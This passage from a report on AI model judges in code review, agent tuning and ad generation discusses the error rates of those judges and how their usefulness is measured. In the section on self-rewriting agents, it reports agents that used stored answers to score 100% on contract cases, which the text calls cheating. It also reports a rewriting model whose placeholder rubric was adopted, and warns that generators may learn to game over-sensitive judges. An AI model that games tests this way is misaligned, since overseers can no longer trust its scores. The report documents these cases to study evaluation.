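About 144 of the 667 pairs that nobody reviews would still have the wrong winner, including some with a wide gap in score. A defect that the judges don't detect can't narrow the gap. Diao and colleagues delayed the sound in some videos by 0.5 or 1.5 seconds. None of the judge's reports mentioned the delay, and many praised the synchronisation. If such a video had much better pictures than its rival, it would win by a wide margin and nobody would review it.

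Pairs of bad videos can also go unreviewed. The 73.3% covers only pairs with a clear human preference, so it leaves out those that people called "both bad". The judges scored these about as highly as the rest. Two unacceptable videos that score 3.6 and 4.2 would produce a confident winner, which could reach a user without anyone checking whether it was good enough.

Reviewing a random sample of 50 of the 667 unreviewed pairs would reveal some of these failures. Reviewers should find about 11 wrong winners, and they could also mark unacceptable videos. This would show the developer which defects the judges miss, but it would not correct the remaining verdicts.

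For accept-or-reject decisions, comparing how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects can suggest a better rule for choosing which cases people review. In the study by Shi and colleagues, sending the 34 disputed patches to people would have raised agreement from 78% to 91%, but the team knew which patches were disputed only because three people had already reviewed them all. A developer could instead keep the judge's rejections, of which 49 were right and 3 wrong, and have people check all 63 patches it accepted. If those checks were correct, agreement would reach 97%. People would review more than half of the patches, but they would catch the judge's confident wrong acceptances as well as its doubtful ones.

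## Records from judges in use

Companies that run model judges every day see far more cases than any experiment covers, and nobody picked those cases to suit a test. But the companies seldom know which verdicts were right, and many of them sell the judge they are reporting on.

OpenAI has published one of the fuller accounts of a model judge in use. Its coding agent, Codex, writes and reviews software changes. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) reports that by October 2025 the reviewer was reviewing more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. Trębacz (2025) said in a talk with the same title that it also reviews every pull request in OpenAI's own repositories.

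Unlike CriticGPT, the reviewer can search the whole repository and run code. In the team's tests with GPT-5, the model found many serious problems when given only the diff, but it also raised many false alarms. With repository access and code execution, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training the model specifically for review improved it further. The team does not report separate results for repository access and for running code.

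Experienced engineers rated the comments, but Trębacz said that even they struggled to tell whether a comment was right when they didn't maintain the code. This is one reason OpenAI also relies on what code authors do with the comments in daily work.

### When a comment is worth making

A review comment takes up the author's time even when it is right. Trębacz and colleagues therefore want comments that maximise this value:

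P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

P(correct) is the chance that the reported problem is real, and P(incorrect) is the chance that it isn't. The cost saved is the damage the bug would have done. The code's author has to check the comment whether or not it is right. A false alarm does further damage, for example when the author breaks working code or starts ignoring the reviewer.

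Suppose a comment has a 60% chance of being right about a bug that would take two hours to clean up later. Checking the comment takes 15 minutes, and a false alarm does harm equivalent to losing another 20. The comment's expected value is 0.6 × 120 − 15 − 0.4 × 20 = 49 minutes. With these numbers, the comment is worth making whenever P(correct) is above 25%. A comment about a typo in someone's private notes can have a negative value even if it is certainly right, because reading it takes more time than fixing the typo would save.

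Checking a comment can take much longer than expected. Trębacz described dismissing a comment and discovering only after an hour's work that it was right. If checking takes 60 minutes in the example, the value drops from 49 minutes to 4.

OpenAI hasn't published the costs it assumes, and it describes its balance between missed bugs and false alarms as "an opinionated guess". Developers can shift that balance with written instructions. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, July 2026) describes rules for individual repositories. One rule protects the name of an internal notification, because a seemingly harmless renaming would stop software that listens for the old name from receiving it. In a test with known rule violations, the reviewer found 98% of the required problems when given such rules, compared with 58.3% for the baseline version. The post doesn't update OpenAI's figures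 on how authors respond to comments.

### A different judge for training

OpenAI uses a different design for the automated checks that reward Codex during training. Those checks should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if that makes them over-sensitive. No developer has to read the errors they flag, so most of the cost terms in the formula no longer apply. As with Gumbsch and colleagues' robot judge, accepting a mistake does more harm in training than rejecting a good attempt.

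The checks used in training can also draw on extra information about the task and enforce precise instructions without guessing what the developer meant. The deployed reviewer has to work from incomplete requests and unwritten conventions, so it must be more careful about reporting errors.

An over-sensitive judge can still be a problem in training. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a generator trained too hard against one may learn to write overly cautious or stylised code. For instance, it might surround every line with needless error handling, which the judge would accept but developers would dislike.

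### What authors do with the comments

The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Authors change the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written code.

An edit doesn't prove that the comment was right. An author may make a harmless change because that is quicker than arguing, and OpenAI notes that authors often use Codex to make the edit. The edit may also leave the problem in place. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives an example in which a reviewer points out that a function accepts −3 when it should reject every quantity of zero or less. The code's author blocks negative numbers, but the function still accepts zero. Alenezi built artificial revision histories from small programs and tested a rule that counts a comment as resolved once the code it refers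 to has changed. The rule wrongly counted the comment as resolved in 72.9% of the revisions where the problem was still present.

A comment may be right even if the developer makes no edit. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, read 470 discussions of comments that developers had left unresolved on GitHub. In 25 of them, the developer acknowledged that the suggestion was valid or potentially useful but put it off. In 114, the developer had accepted the comment but not closed the thread. The suggestion was incorrect in 67, and in another 112 the developer said the code was that way on purpose. These discussions may not be typical, because only about 7% of unresolved comments received any reply.

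The choice of measure can change which reviewer ranks higher. Cynthia and colleagues counted comment threads that someone had marked as resolved. Zhao, in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, reports a comparison by Cursor, which sells the reviewer Bugbot. Cursor used a language model to decide whether the code's author had addressed each comment by the time the change was merged.

| Reviewer | Thread marked resolved | Addressed by merging, according to a model |
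| --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub Copilot | 72.9% | 46.7% |
| Cursor | 67.2% | 78.1% |
| OpenAI Codex | 54.8% | 45.1% |

The two comparisons used different public repositories, and the products may have changed between them. Zhao counts comments that authors didn't address as false positives, but a useful comment can go unaddressed, as with the 25 suggestions that developers put off.

Older tools did much worse. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that developers addressed 0.9% to 19.2% of comments from four AI reviewers on GitHub, compared with 60% of comments from people. A model applied the same labels to both sets of comments, so this gap is more informative than a comparison between two companies' own figures.

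Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) reports that the share of the company's pull requests receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced its model reviewer. The reviewer finds something in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines and in 31% of those under 50 lines. Engineers mark fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect, but that figure may leave out comments they ignore without marking. A review costs $15 to $25 on average, around 200 times what Shen and colleagues paid per Django patch. People still decide whether to approve each change.

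GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that Copilot comments in 71% of its reviews. GitHub tracks thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions and whether authors resolve the flagged issues before merging. After a switch to a more advanced model, positive feedback rose by 6% and reviews took 16% longer. Like OpenAI's edit rates, these measures cover only the problems that Copilot raised.

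### Bugs that nobody reports

Codex uses the same underlying model to write and review code, so it may miss its own errors in review. Trębacz and colleagues say they have no clean way to measure this. They compare how often code authors act on review comments about Codex's code and about other code, and take the similar rates (46% and 53%) as a sign that the reviewer still works on Codex's own code.

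Those rates could be similar even if the reviewer missed far more bugs in Codex's code. Suppose each kind of code contains 100 bugs, and authors fix every real bug the reviewer reports and ignore every false alarm. In the human-written code, the reviewer finds 60 bugs, misses 40 and raises 53 false alarms, so authors act on 60 of 113 comments, or 53%. In Codex's code, it finds 30 bugs, misses 70 and raises 35 false alarms, so authors act on 30 of 65 comments, or 46%.

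A separate test comes closer to measuring missed bugs. The team collected problems that an earlier reviewer had found and authors had confirmed, then checked how many the newer reviewer caught with different amounts of computing. It caught a large share even with a small fraction of the computing that the code-writing model had used. But it consistently caught more in human-written code than in Codex's, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster with less computing.

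Shared errors would produce this pattern, but the bugs in Codex's code may also be harder to find. The test can't reveal a bug that both generations of the reviewer miss, because the earlier generation supplied the list of bugs.

Failures after release provide a more independent list of faulty changes, because they show that something was wrong whatever any reviewer thought at the time. OpenAI describes how the software company Datadog reconstructed old pull requests that had contributed to incidents and ran Codex on each of them. This test covers only bugs serious enough to cause an incident, and it doesn't measure how many false alarms Codex would raise on sound changes.

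### Trusting a clean review

Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk" because teams could treat a review without comments as a guarantee of safety. Trębacz said in the talk that OpenAI had already started to see people depend on the reviewer this way, though this was not yet prominent.

Such trust can cancel out the tool's benefit. Suppose 100 changes each contain a bug, and the tool catches 50 of the bugs. If people still check the other changes and catch half of the remaining bugs, 25 get through. If people skip every change the tool doesn't flag, 50 get through, as many as if they had reviewed every change without the tool.

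OpenAI reports that fewer merged pull requests now need a later bug fix, which suggests this hasn't happened there. But it gives no numbers or comparison group, and better code from newer models could also explain the drop. Srikanth's later post still describes Codex as "an additional reviewer" alongside tests and required approvals.

### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Some companies use a judge to improve an agent without retraining it. One model rewrites the agent's instructions, the judge scores the results, and the software keeps the highest-scoring instructions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running such loops for contract analysis, legal compliance and code quality.

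In one loop, a judge rated directories of code from 1 to 5, and a second model repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to the reference scores. With the tuned instructions, the judge gave the exact reference score 80% of the time on the 15 directories used for tuning and 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54.

The two figures use different kinds of label, so the gap between them may not mean that the judge was fitted too closely to its examples. Senior engineers scored the 15 directories in the tuning set. A model tuned to match the engineers scored the other 39, so the 51.9% mostly measures agreement between two models. The tuning set is also so small that 12 matches out of 15 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 52% to 96%, even if nobody had tuned the judge on those cases.

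Four rounds of rewriting the scoring rules brought no improvement. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised exact matches from 23 to 28 of 54. Wahi considers this the only reliable gain, but 28 is only three more than the judge got with the original instructions, and each figure comes from a single run.

In one early run, the rewriting model replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing usable scores, and the software silently gave everything a score of 3. A constant 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's real scores, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the broken instructions.

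In another evaluation, agents found stored answers in their working folder and scored 100% on 47 contract cases, compared with 68.1% without access to the files. One faulty stored answer exposed the cheating, because no honest agent would have given it. Wahi now deliberately includes cases with faulty answers.

Wahi addresses this by letting fixed rules and repeated tests overrule the judge. Over about 50 rounds, the rules and tests blocked or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had passed a model judge's review and then made the results worse, in one case cutting the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

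### Advertisements and product pictures

Companies have published much less about judges of generated images, speech and video in daily use. One detailed record comes from Anoki, whose system turns product listings into 15-second video ads. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes how five staff members reviewed 120 ads with the judges' findings on screen. One judge compares each scene with the product's catalogue photos. In a separate set of 120 scenes that people had labelled without seeing its output, this judge caught 26 of 29 product defects, but 30 of its 56 flags were wrong.

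The findings led reviewers to report many more product errors. On 60 of the ads, the majority of reviewers who had the findings marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes. Two people who later reviewed the same ads without the findings marked it as wrong in 26% of scenes on average. One of these two had reviewed the ads both ways, and marked 57% of scenes with the findings and 19% without.

The judge's findings may have helped people see real defects or led them to mark false ones. Its error rates offer a rough way to tell. In the labelled set, it flagged 90% of defective scenes and 33% of sound ones. It flagged 70% of scenes in the 120 ads, which would imply that about 65% were defective if those error rates carried over. That is much closer to the share people marked when they saw the findings than when they didn't. The estimate is fragile because the team had used the labelled set to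 choose the judge's design and had left out scenes on which its labellers were split.

The reviewer who saw the ads both with and without the findings also seemed to tire when working without them. The share of scenes they marked fell from 25% in the first 20 ads to 12% in the last 20, and their typical review time fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With the findings, the share stayed between 50% and 61%.

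The speech judge was less useful. On separately labelled lines from an older voice system, it raised 90 flags and caught 28 of 43 mispronunciations. In the review of the 120 ads, people rejected 153 of the 187 lines it flagged. Transcripts from two newer speech recognisers hid such errors on 30% and 46% of the faulty lines tested, because they contained the scripted word instead of the one spoken.

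For images, Amazon researchers have published an estimate rather than an operating record. In *Cost Savings from Automatic Quality Assessment of Generated Images*, Giro-i-Nieto, Andreou and colleagues (2025) tested a filter for product pictures with generated backgrounds. Human reviewers would accept 18.7% of the pictures without the filter and 40% of those that passed it, so getting 100 usable pictures would take 250 human reviews instead of about 535. The filter was a small classifier trained on human labels, because a general vision-language model had proved unreliable.

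The filter also rejected about 79% of the usable pictures. This loss hardly matters when a picture costs 0.4 cents to generate and about 50 cents to review. The team estimates that the filter would still cut total costs by about half.
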